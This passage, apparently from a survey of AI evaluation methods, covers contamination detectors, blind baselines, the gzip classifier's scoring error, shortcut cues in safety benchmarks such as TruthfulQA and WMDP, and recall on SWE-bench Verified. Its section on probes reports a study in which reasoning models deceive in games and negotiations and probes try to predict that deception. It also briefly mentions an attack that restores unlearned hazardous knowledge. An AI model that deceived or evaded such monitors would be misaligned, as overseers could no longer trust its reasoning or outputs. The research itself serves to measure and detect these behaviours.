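The baseline scored below the best detector on three of the six sets, but its AUC was still at least 0.849 on two of those three, so the groups in those two sets clearly differ as well. Only WikiMIA-hard comes close to a fair test, and the best detector's score on it is modest.

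Emelyanov and colleagues also describe LAION-MI as mostly unaffected, because their baseline found just 1.11% of its members at a 1% false-alarm rate, about what guessing would achieve. They list it among the image sets and presumably used only image features. Das and colleagues had found 8.9% using the captions. A blind baseline's failure therefore doesn't show that a test set is unaffected, since members and non-members may differ in features the baseline didn't use.

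Emelyanov and colleagues used random splits for their own detector and trained it on pairs of models, one fine-tuned on the data and one not. Both models score the same texts, so the wording can't reveal which model was fine-tuned. On image tasks, the AUC was 0.962 to 0.997 when they trained and tested the detector on the same model, but as low as 0.658 when they tested it on a different one. These results are for fine-tuned models, where detection is usually easier.

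### Detectors that judge a whole benchmark

Evaluators usually care more about whether a model was trained on a benchmark than about any single question. Dataset-level detectors combine weak evidence from many texts to answer this. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, June 2026) tested three of these detectors on 25 models. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

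LLM Dataset Inference needs a reference set that the model has certainly not seen. It calculates several scores for every text, such as the loss, and uses part of the data to learn how to combine them. It then runs a statistical test on the rest to check whether the suspect texts score as more familiar to the model than the reference texts. When Zarzecki and colleagues tested it on random splits of four parts of the Pile, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. They then used each benchmark's test split as the reference for its training split. The method wrongly flagged all three sizes of OLMo 2 as trained on the training splits of MMLU and DROP, a reading test, although the developers had used neither. These false alarms probably occurred because a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty or style.

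CoDeC places another example from the same dataset before each text and measures whether the model's confidence rises or falls. An example usually raises confidence on unfamiliar data, so CoDeC reports contamination if confidence falls for more than 80% of the texts. On the Pile, it flagged every training and held-out split, so it was right half the time. It can distinguish familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones, but not which split a model trained on.

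Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a generator on part of the suspect data and uses it to write new endings for the rest. These generated endings serve as non-members. The method then trains two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. The first is a built-in blind baseline that uses only the text, while the second also uses scores from the model under investigation. If the second does significantly better, the model probably trained on the real text.

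With 2,000 documents per set, about the size of a benchmark, the generated text was a poor imitation. The text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.788 to 0.899, and the model's scores added little. The method was right in 12 of 32 cases, while always answering "not trained" would have been right in 16. Zarzecki and colleagues then used generated text from a model trained on nearly all of each Pile subset. The text-only AUC fell to between 0.506 and 0.570, and the method was right in 23 cases, but few benchmarks contain enough text to train a generator this way.

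The detectors also often missed contamination. LLM Dataset Inference failed to detect the training split of MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions, in any of the medical models. Zarzecki and colleagues nevertheless infer that Google's Gemma 3 models probably weren't trained on GSM8K's training split, because this method flagged the other model families but not Gemma. That is weak evidence, given how often the method misses real contamination. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend relying mainly on developers to disclose their training data.

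### Whether the detectors use the same cues

A blind baseline's success doesn't prove that a detector uses the same cues. The detector could pick up real traces of memorization even on a test set where dates alone would separate seen texts from unseen ones. Das and colleagues say only that nobody can rule out that the detector relies on such cues. That is enough to disqualify the test set, because whoever proposes a detector has to show that it works.

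Duan and colleagues also provide direct evidence that detectors respond to differences between texts. They kept the members and the Pythia models the same and chose non-members from progressively later dates. The detectors' scores improved as the gap in dates grew, although the models' memory of the members can't have changed. The false alarms on MMLU and DROP also suggest this, provided that no copies of those questions reached OLMo 2 by another route. The drop to chance on random splits is weaker evidence, since many of the earlier high scores came from other models, which may have memorized more than Pythia.

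Das and colleagues go too far, however, in describing detectors that a blind baseline outperforms as "worse than chance". The baseline learns from labelled members and non-members of the same test set, while a detector based on loss usually has no labelled examples. The detector could therefore do worse than the baseline and still carry some information about what the model has memorized. A better test than comparing the two is to add the detector's score to the text-only classifier, as Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does, and see whether the classifier improves. One could also run the detector on a second model trained on neither group. If it separates members from non-members just as well, it is responding to differences between the texts themselves.

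### The gzip classifier and its errors

Simple baselines can be wrong too. The best-known example is a text classifier built on gzip, which Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*. It sorts texts by topic, using the idea that two texts on the same subject share more strings and so compress better together. If a and b are the compressed sizes of two texts, with a the smaller, and j is the compressed size of the two joined together, the normalized compression distance is:

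NCD = (j − a) / b

The distance is near 0 for two copies of the same text and near 1 for texts with nothing in common. Jiang and colleagues compare three news sentences. The first is about a flying microrobot from the Japanese company Seiko Epson, the second about a tiny flying robot unveiled in Japan, and the third about the swimmer Michael Phelps. Suppose they compress separately to 80, 75 and 78 bytes (invented sizes), the first and second together to 129, and the first and third together to 137. The distance is then (129 − 75)/80 = 0.68 between the two robot sentences and (137 − 78)/80 = 0.74 between the first and third.

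To classify a new text, the program measures its distance to every labelled example, takes the k nearest and picks their most common label. Gzip's short window matters less when the program compares texts in pairs than when it joins all the examples of a class. On long Chinese news articles, with 100 examples per class, the pairwise method was 86.2% accurate, compared with 74.1% for the joined one.

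Jiang and colleagues reported that gzip beat BERT, a neural network with 109 million parameters, on all five datasets in languages or scripts that BERT had not trained on, but their scoring was wrong. They had set k to 2, so the two nearest examples often had different labels, and when they did, the code counted the answer as right if either label was right. Ken Schutte found the error and described it in a blog post, which Ericsson (2023) discusses in *Low-Resource Text Classification*. According to Sinai (2023), the error was hard to spot because the code mixed prediction and scoring in one loop.

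Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the scores as if a coin toss had settled each tie. If 60% of answers are right without a tie and another 20% are ties that include the right label, the faulty method gives 80% and the fair one 70%. Opitz also tested two word-based baselines. The simpler one replaces compression with a distance based on shared words:

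distance = 1 − (number of words in both texts / number of different words in either)

The word-overlap baseline ignores words of three letters or fewer. The robot sentences share only "flying" out of 14 different words, so their distance is 0.93. The first robot sentence and the swimming sentence share no words, so their distance is 1. The other baseline is a trained classifier that gives every word a weight for each topic.

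| Dataset | gzip, faulty scoring | gzip, corrected | Shared words, corrected | Trained word weights | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1% | 82.8% | 82.5% | 88.9% | 83.8% |
| Kirundi news | 90.5% | 80.7% | 84.0% | 89.9% | 87.9% |
| Swahili news | 92.7% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| 20News (English) | 68.5% | 56.3% | 57.8% | 85.3% | 86.8% |
| Mean of seven datasets | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 87.8% | 88.1% |

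After the correction, gzip no longer beat BERT on any of the three African-language datasets. Counting shared words worked slightly better than gzip on average and was much faster, taking five minutes in one test with 100 examples per class, compared with almost 16 hours for gzip. But with only five examples per class and k set to 1, gzip still beat BERT on Kinyarwanda and Swahili news, though not on Kirundi, and the trained word weights beat both.

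A fourth dataset, of Filipino posts about dengue fever, appears to have been completely contaminated, with a test set identical to its training set, probably because of an error in loading the data. Each test text's nearest neighbour was then its own copy, and the faulty rule needed only one of two labels to be right, which explains gzip's reported accuracy of 99.8%.

If gzip seemed to answer 90% of a benchmark's items, an evaluator who trusted such a baseline would conclude that the benchmark was full of shortcuts, when the cause might be a scoring error or duplicated items. Shuffling the training labels would have exposed the scoring error. With two equally common classes, a classifier trained on shuffled labels should be right about half the time, but the faulty rule would give about 75%, because it accepts either of two labels, and at least one of two random labels is right three times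 in four. Searching for items that occur in both the training and test portions would have revealed the duplicates. Word-count classifiers for safety labels need the same checks.

### Choosing a compressor

gzip may also miss patterns that another compressor would find. In September 2026, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared compressors on answers from language models to open-ended questions. They wanted to know whether models whose answers compress well together also make the same mistakes on benchmarks. To remove the effects of length and of how often each character occurs, they shuffled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions didn't predict.

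They also created pairs of artificial sequences to test what each compressor carries over from one text to the next. In some pairs, both sequences followed the same rule for which byte tends to come after which. The table shows how much sharing this rule improved compression, as a fraction of the compressed size. The last column is the correlation between the adjusted distance and shared wrong answers, averaged over ten benchmarks and controlling for ability and similarity of meaning.

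| Compressor | Rank agreement with PPMd | Gain from a shared rule | Correlation with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMd (a version of PPM) | – | 0.130 | −0.216 |
| CTW (mixes contexts of several lengths) | 0.958 | 0.120 | −0.163 |
| bzip2 | 0.942 | 0.087 | −0.101 |
| LZMA | 0.918 | 0.037 | – |
| gzip | 0.951 | 0.036 | −0.070 |

All the compressors ranked pairs of models in nearly the same order, but PPMd's correlation with shared errors was three times as strong as gzip's. When Tieman and Markou used two stronger models to measure similarity of meaning, PPMd's correlation remained negative, at −0.128 and −0.106, while gzip's became slightly positive. The compressors that gained more from a shared rule also had stronger correlations.

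A compressor that makes files smaller isn't always a better classifier. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, bzip2 compressed English news to 2.57 bits per character, compared with 3.38 for gzip, but had the lowest accuracy of four compressors on two of three datasets. They suspect that bzip2 loses information about character order because it rearranges the characters before compressing them. If gzip finds no pattern in a benchmark, an evaluator should therefore try PPMd and a word-count classifier before concluding that there is none.

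## Running simple predictors on safety benchmarks

A classifier given only the text can expose a flawed membership test, and evaluators can use the same kind of program to look for shortcuts in a safety benchmark. They withhold information the task requires and check how often a simple predictor still answers correctly. For a multiple-choice test, they might give the predictor the options without the question. For texts labelled safe or unsafe, they might give it only surface features, such as the texts' length or the words they contain.

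Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If a predictor that never sees the question is right 40% of the time, a model could also score 40% without the ability the test is meant to measure. But this result describes only the benchmark, and a particular model may still have reached the same answers by knowing the subject.

The simplest predictors are fixed rules that need no training. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video benchmarks, tests rules that pick the longest option, the shortest, or the one that shares the most words with the question. Two other rules pick the option that is most or least similar to the others. They calculate the share of words that each pair of options has in common, as in the word-overlap classifier for news topics, and average it for each option.

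In the train question, "2 hours 25 minutes" has an average similarity of 0.60 to the other options. The options with 15 and 35 minutes each have 0.51, and "3 hours 25 minutes" has 0.42, so picking the most similar option gives the right answer. Picking the longest option doesn't help, because all four have 18 characters. The study scores such a tie as the chance of guessing right, here one in four. This avoids the mistake in the gzip classifier's code, which gave full credit whenever either of two tied labels was right.

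### TruthfulQA before and after its revision

TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a misconception. According to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that test-taking tricks worked on the original multiple-choice version. One trick was to pick the odd one out, which can work when several wrong options are versions of the same misconception. Another was to eliminate paraphrases, since two options that mean the same thing can't both be the only right answer. A small classifier that was not given the question came close to the best reported scores.

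In response, TruthfulQA added a version with only two options per question, a right answer and the best wrong one. Neither trick works with two options, but the right and wrong answers can still differ in style. The right answer to an invented question about whether goldfish have a three-second memory might be "No, goldfish can remember things for months", and the wrong one "Goldfish forget everything after three seconds". If most right answers in the benchmark contain a "no" or "not", a program can find them by counting these words.

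Namjoo and colleagues tested for this on all 790 question pairs in the revised version. They calculated six features of each answer:

- the number of negation words
- whether the answer starts with a negation
- the share of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average length of a word
- the proportion of different words

They then trained a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, on the answers to four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. They repeated this until the classifier had been tested on all 1,580 answers, always keeping the two answers to a question together in either the training set or the test set. The model classified each answer separately, without access to the question. It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its AUC was 0.715.

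Negation was the most useful cue. Removing the count of negation words lowered accuracy to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than one point. Removing both negation features lowered the AUC to 0.592, so these features account for more than half of the AUC's margin over chance.

The classifier's accuracy was higher than 66.9%, the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures measure different things. The classifier also had the advantage of training on more than a thousand labelled answers from the same benchmark.

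They also mention a higher score, 83%, from Chandak and others, who fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between the two answers without the question. That score is harder to interpret because the model may have used facts from its training, such as that goldfish remember things for months. A program that only counts words and letters has no such facts to use, so its 68.9% is better evidence of a shortcut.

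Other benchmarks have larger problems. On HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can recognize invented answers, the same six features gave an AUC of 0.973. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so length alone identifies most of them. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same flaw in 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples, which were copied from HaluEval QA.

To reduce the shortcuts in TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues removed the question pairs that reinforced them most. They scored each pair by how far its two answers differed in the typical direction, such as the right answer having more negations, and gave more weight to features the classifier relied on. They removed the pair with the highest score, retrained the classifier, and repeated this until its AUC was at most 0.53. They then put back any pairs that didn't raise the AUC above 0.53.

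The classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2% on the remaining 476 pairs. This was almost guaranteed, because Namjoo and colleagues chose those pairs using the same six features that the classifier uses. They point out that a classifier with other features might still find shortcuts.

### Guessing on a test of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to estimate how much a model knows that could help someone cause serious harm. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), experts wrote its 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 408 cover chemistry and 1,987 cover cybersecurity.

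Researchers use WMDP to test unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. A model that had lost all of this knowledge would be expected to score 25% by guessing. But *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is right in 42% of the biology questions. By always choosing the longest option, the model could get about 535 of these questions right, compared with 318 by guessing, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the unlearning had failed. This shortcut makes a model look more dangerous than it is, unlike the one on TruthfulQA, which makes a model look more truthful.

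Options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" were also right most of the time. The study found that gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, tended to choose them regardless of the other options. It even chose "All of the above" when that option was listed first, where the phrase makes no sense.

The researchers also gave gemma-2b-it each question with its options in all 24 possible orders. The model was right every time on 172 questions. On 39 of these, it was still right in all 24 orders after they removed the question text. A preference for a particular letter can't explain this, because the right answer's letter changes with the order. Luck could explain some of it, because if the model always prefers a certain option for its wording, that option will be right on about a quarter of such questions even if the wording has nothing to do with the answer. Counting how often the model chose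 the same wrong option in all 24 orders without the question text would help estimate the effect of luck.

The evidence for the cybersecurity questions is weaker. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 questions to find out why unlearning didn't last on some of them. An attack on the model raised its accuracy again on 21 questions. The longest option was correct on 11 of these (52%) and on one of the other seven. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers decided to check length only after a language model had examined the same questions for patterns.

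One question in that study asks what a setting called "max_len" does in a software-testing tool. The right answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input, which someone who has never used the tool could guess from the name. A predictor that sees only the answer options would miss this shortcut, so its failure on a question doesn't show that the question requires expertise.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) dealt with the problem by filtering the benchmark. The study tested whether removing hazardous material from the training data keeps a model from learning it, so scores inflated by guessing would have hidden part of the effect. The researchers gave language models only the answer options for each biology question and removed the questions the models could answer this way. The remaining 868 questions, about two-thirds of the original set, form a subset called WMDP-Bio Robust.

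Using language models for this filter risks contamination, since a model trained on WMDP might have memorized the answers and could pick them from the options alone. The researchers therefore included Llama 3.3, whose stated knowledge cutoff of December 2023 is earlier than WMDP's release in March 2024. The filter can also remove questions that do test knowledge. If only one of the four options is a true statement, a model that has learned the relevant biology may choose it without seeing the question.

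The models in the study scored much higher on the removed questions than on the remaining 868. Selection explains part of this gap, because the questions were removed for being easy for language models to guess. If a fixed rule, such as picking the longest option, also did much worse on the remaining questions, that would be stronger evidence.

### Answering "unsafe" every time

The simplest predictor ignores its input and always gives the same answer. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tried this on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of what AI agents did are safe or unsafe. The version they used has 571 records, 52.7% of them unsafe.

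R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the judge catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of unsafe records in the benchmark, 0.527. This gives:

F1 = 2(0.527) / 1.527 = 0.690

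Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than this, with an F1 between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. F1 does not directly reward recognizing a safe record, so a judge that flags everything loses little. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on unsafe records and the accuracy on safe ones, so that judge scores only 0.5, the same as guessing.

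The next table compares it with four real models. Wang and colleagues report each model's balanced accuracy and its accuracy on safe records, and the approximate figures are calculated from those two numbers.

| Judge | Unsafe records caught | Safe records flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 100% | 96% | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
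| o3-mini | about 55% | 3% | 0.702 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-Nemo | about 46% | 20% | about 0.56 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 84% | 14% | about 0.85 | 0.85 |

Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini have almost the same F1, but Llama flags nearly everything, while o3-mini rarely flags a safe record and misses almost half of the unsafe ones. Mistral-Nemo is clearly better than guessing but has a lower F1 than the constant answer.

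The F1 score of a predictor that always answers "unsafe" depends on the share of unsafe records. It would be 0.947 if 90% of the records were unsafe and 0.182 if 10% were. An F1 of 0.8 could therefore be excellent on one benchmark and worse than this baseline on another. Evaluators can calculate the baseline from the labels alone.

An agent that does nothing is a similar baseline for benchmarks in which a model has to act. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete. Wang and colleagues subtract this from 1 to get a safety score, so an agent that does nothing should score close to 1. An agent that tries the tasks but isn't capable enough to complete them would also score well. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of 18 models (0.89) and one of the lowest scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The safety score doesn't distinguish refusing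 a task from failing at it, so Llama-3.1-8B may have refused more often than the other models or failed more often.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) found that length and wording can predict the labels in agent-safety data, although this doesn't show that a model relies on these cues.

### Word counts beside probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Researchers use probes to check whether a model represents something, such as whether a request is dangerous. But activations also contain information about which words are in the text, so a probe may do well by detecting words common in dangerous requests.

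Namjoo and colleagues showed that classifiers can learn surface cues from TruthfulQA. They trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using TruthfulQA's answers and labels, and tested them on 131 new questions with the usual cues reversed. In these questions, the false answers contained negations and hedges, while the true ones were short, positive statements. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B had learned the cues so well that it did worse than guessing, choosing the true answer only 26.7% of the time. Training on a cleaned subset of 476 pairs raised this to 45.0%, while training on random subsets of the same size gave an average of 24.2%. The cleaned data significantly improved five of the nine classifiers on the reversed questions but made little difference on ordinary ones.

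Researchers train a text-only classifier on the same labels as a probe to find out how much of the probe's success could be explained by words alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual method, a bag-of-words classifier that gives rare words more weight and learns how strongly each word points to "unsafe". In an invented example, if "kill" had a weighted score of +2, "Python" −3 and every other word zero, the question "How do I kill a Python process?" would total −1, or a 27% probability of being unsafe. Other classifiers in the study used word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or prompt length alone.

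*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text-only classifier and the constant answer that is right most often. The study reports the difference between the probe's best accuracy and that of the strongest baseline. Such a difference can overstate the probe's advantage if researchers try the probe on many layers and use the test data to choose the best one.

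In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) found that classifiers based on word counts do well on some standard safety benchmarks, especially when distinctive keywords appear in both the training and the test data. Their toxicity probe on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUC of 0.976, but toxic messages often contain words that polite ones don't, so vocabulary could account for part of that score. The word-count classifiers did substantially worse when Lee and Kondor held out certain keywords, presumably because the classifiers had no weights for words that appeared only in the test data.

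*Baszta* (2026) reports that a Polish safety classifier built on a neural network scored 0.911, averaged over categories of harm, while a classifier using word and character frequencies scored 0.868. On a test from another source, their scores fell to 0.496 and 0.462. The network's small advantage suggests that much of the original task depended on vocabulary.

The result can also depend heavily on how similar the safe and unsafe texts are. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that word and character classifiers had an AUC of 0.976 to 0.987 on a broad safety test, but only 0.535 to 0.567 on matched pairs of safe and unsafe texts. Matching seems to have removed the shortcuts only for classifiers trained on other data. When the training data included some of the matched pairs, text-only classifiers reached 0.865 to 0.955 on the rest, and on one of the sets, probes did no better than these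 classifiers. The matched pairs must therefore also have had consistent differences in wording that a classifier could learn from examples.

Word counts did much worse at recognizing high-stakes interactions, conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on synthetic conversations and tested it on six other datasets. Its average AUC was 0.916, far above that of a word-frequency classifier trained on the same conversations. But they had already used a bag-of-words classifier to remove training conversations in which words like "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label. This left the word-frequency classifier with fewer useful words to learn, so the comparison doesn't show how much vocabulary could have helped on the test data.

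Misleading words also affected the probe. It labelled a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency".

On deceptive reasoning, prediction from word counts was close to chance. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) placed four reasoning models in five situations where deception would benefit them, including a card game, a used-car sale and a salary negotiation. They wanted to predict the sentence at which a model becomes committed to deceiving. To find these sentences, they stopped a model's written reasoning after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations, and measured the share that ended in deception. If adding one sentence raised this share by more than 30 percentage points, they counted that sentence as a point of commitment.

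They then trained classifiers on four of the situations and tested them on the fifth. The table shows average AUCs. The word classifier used only the latest sentence, which worked better than using all the reasoning so far.

| Model | Word frequencies | Activations | Attention and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.482 | 0.645 | 0.708 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.491 | 0.705 | 0.701 |
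| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.544 | 0.714 | 0.755 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.728 |

The last column adds measurements of which earlier words the model was attending to. Even these classifiers make many mistakes, but they clearly detect something that carries over from one situation to another, which word frequencies don't. Deceptive reasoning may still have typical wording within a single situation, but words that suggest a used-car seller is about to hide a fault are unlikely to help with a card game. The labels are also imperfect. In a maze task, Merrill and Srivastava counted any advice that wasn't on a shortest route as deceptive, so some of the advice labeled deceptive may have been a navigation mistake.

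Internal activity can also help detect a safety classifier's mistakes. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained probes to recognize when a classifier had wrongly judged an item safe. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught 29 to 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers had missed. Predictors based on word and character frequencies caught 7 to 56%, and trailed the probes by at least 21.6 percentage points in every case. The comparison somewhat favoured the probes, because Sandoval and Topcu tuned a setting that limits overfitting for the probes but left it at its default for the text-based predictors. They also cite an earlier critique, which found that n-gram baselines do about as well as probes at recognizing malicious requests. The two results can both be right, because recognizing a malicious request is a different task from predicting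 another classifier's errors.

### What a high or low baseline score means

A high baseline score doesn't show that a model uses the shortcut. An evaluator can look for signs that it does by comparing the model's accuracy on items where the shortcut works and items where it fails. Suppose picking the longest option is right on 42% of questions and a model scores 60% overall. If the model scores about 60% on each group, it probably doesn't depend much on length. If it scores 90% where the longest option is right and 38% where it isn't, length may explain much of its overall score. Questions whose longest option is right could also be easier for other reasons, so a better test would be to rewrite the options to equal lengths and run the model again.

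A low baseline score rules out only the patterns that the predictor could have found. For example, the six features that Namjoo and colleagues used can't detect a suspicious word like "always" in the wrong answers.

A probe that beats word counts is using more than word frequencies, but the extra information may still come from the text. McKenzie and colleagues also prompted Llama-3.3-70B to classify the conversations, and its average AUC was 0.929, slightly higher than the 0.916 of the probe on its activations. The prompted model was given only the conversations, so a capable reader could get most of what the probe detected from the text alone. The probe's main advantage was needing far less computation.

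One objection to these tests is that some surface cues are legitimate evidence. Insults are part of what makes a message toxic, so a classifier can reasonably look for them. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, and the natural way to correct a misconception is often to deny it. Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation can be appropriate for this reason. They had a language model write the answers to their 131 ordinary questions, with instructions to write naturally and neither favor nor avoid features such as negation and length. After training on the full TruthfulQA, the six-feature classifier was right on 59.5% of these questions. The cues may therefore carry some information outside the benchmark, although the sample is small and the result may reflect patterns in how that model writes.

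Whether a cue is legitimate depends on what the score is for. A word list is a reasonable way to filter insults on a website if it works on that site's own messages. But if a developer cites a TruthfulQA score as evidence that a model can tell true statements from false ones, correct answers that come from a preference for negative answers shouldn't count. The same preference would make the model reject true statements elsewhere. The test with reversed cues changes the style of the answers but not which one is true, so a predictor that relies on style fails, while one that uses the facts should still do well.

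Beating the baseline doesn't rule out contamination either. A model that memorized every answer would score close to 100%, far above any shortcut, and its lead would look like evidence of ability. A benchmark can also lack these shortcuts and still be contaminated. The six features had an AUC of only 0.509 on PIQA, but Brown and colleagues found that many of its questions overlapped with GPT-3's training data. The training data of Soofi S contained paraphrased TruthfulQA questions, a known case of soft contamination. Removing the items with the strongest shortcuts, as Namjoo and colleagues did for TruthfulQA, doesn't help with this, because the 476 remaining pairs have been public just as long.

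## Measuring verbatim recall in models whose training data is secret

When a developer keeps a model's training data secret, evaluators can still look for signs of contamination in the model's output. If the model's solution to a programming task repeats long stretches of the official solution, the model may have memorized them.

Some overlap is expected because correct solutions to the same task often share code. Evaluators therefore compare it with the same model's overlap on similar tasks it is unlikely to have trained on.

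### Counting shared 5-grams

A common measure is the share of 5-grams in the model's output that also occur in the official solution:

overlap = matching 5-grams in the output / all 5-grams in the output

If the output repeats a 5-gram more often than the official solution does, the extra copies don't count as matches.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The login code should skip a database query when there is no username, and the official fix adds the line `if username is None or password is None: return`. If each word and the colon count as one token each, the line has ten tokens and six 5-grams. The table compares this line with three possible outputs.

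| Output | Matching 5-grams | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| `if username is None or password is None: return` | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| `if username is None or password is None: return None` | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| `if password is None or username is None: return` | 0 of 6 | 0% |

All three lines do the same thing, but swapping the two names leaves no matching 5-grams, so a low overlap doesn't rule out memorization. A high overlap on one short line isn't strong evidence of memorization either, since many programmers would write the same line. Overlap is more informative with longer solutions and many tasks.

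### Recall on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. In each task, a model receives a project's code and an issue, which is a user's description of a problem, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The issues and their official fixes are public on GitHub, which many AI developers use for training data.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, deleted the functions that each official fix changes and asked models to write them. The models received the issue, the names of the missing functions and the rest of the file. For comparison, they also tested the models on newer issues from the same 12 projects, issues from seven other popular Python projects, and C# tasks. The table shows the average 5-gram overlap between the models' code and the official code.

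| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Newer issues, same projects | Other Python projects | C# projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 34.9% | 18.2% | 13.9% | 16.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.6% | 16.5% | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12.7% | 7.7% | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| o3-mini | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 9.8% |

Claude 4 Opus had almost twice as much overlap on SWE-bench Verified as on the newer issues, which suggests it had memorized some of the older code. The evidence is much weaker for GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which had more overlap on the C# tasks than on SWE-bench Verified.

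A model whose output overlaps with a corrected function may have memorized only the older code, since a fix often changes just a few lines and the rest may have been public for years. Liang and colleagues therefore also measured the overlap with the faulty version of each function and subtracted it from the overlap with the corrected one. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' output was closer to the corrected version, while for OpenAI's models the difference was generally below two percentage points. On the newer issues, most models' output was closer to the faulty version, as one would expect if they remembered the old code and had never seen the fix. The difference still isn't a pure measure of recall, because a model that worked out the fix would also produce output closer to the corrected version.

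In another test, models had to name the faulty file given only the issue and the project's name. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Liang and colleagues give 53% as the highest accuracy on the seven other Python projects, although their chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus. Some issues mention the file's path or contain import statements that reveal it. Without those issues, o3's accuracy was 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the other projects.

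Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember individual tasks and are also biased towards the 12 projects. Their data give little support for the second conclusion. o3 was right 59% of the time on newer issues from the same 12 projects and 55% of the time on other projects. Of the ten models, four did better on the other projects than on these newer issues, four did worse and two did equally well. Accuracy drops much more between old and new issues, but memorization may not explain the whole drop. Newer issues can involve files that didn't exist when the models were trained. People also selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess.

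The researchers also gave models the lines just before each changed passage and asked them to continue. Models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of tasks. The researchers ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so we don't know how often the models would have guessed short changes in code they had never seen.

### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

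These results matter for safety because OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified as one measure of autonomous software engineering, which it tracks under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. Contamination could make a model look more capable of working on its own than it is.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In most of these, the hidden tests required a particular implementation or checked for features that weren't in the issue. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, which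 wasn't named in the issue, so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorized details of each task. It gave GPT-5 the official solution and 15 turns to find a prompt that made the model reproduce those details. One judge model rated the answers, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced details of some tasks.

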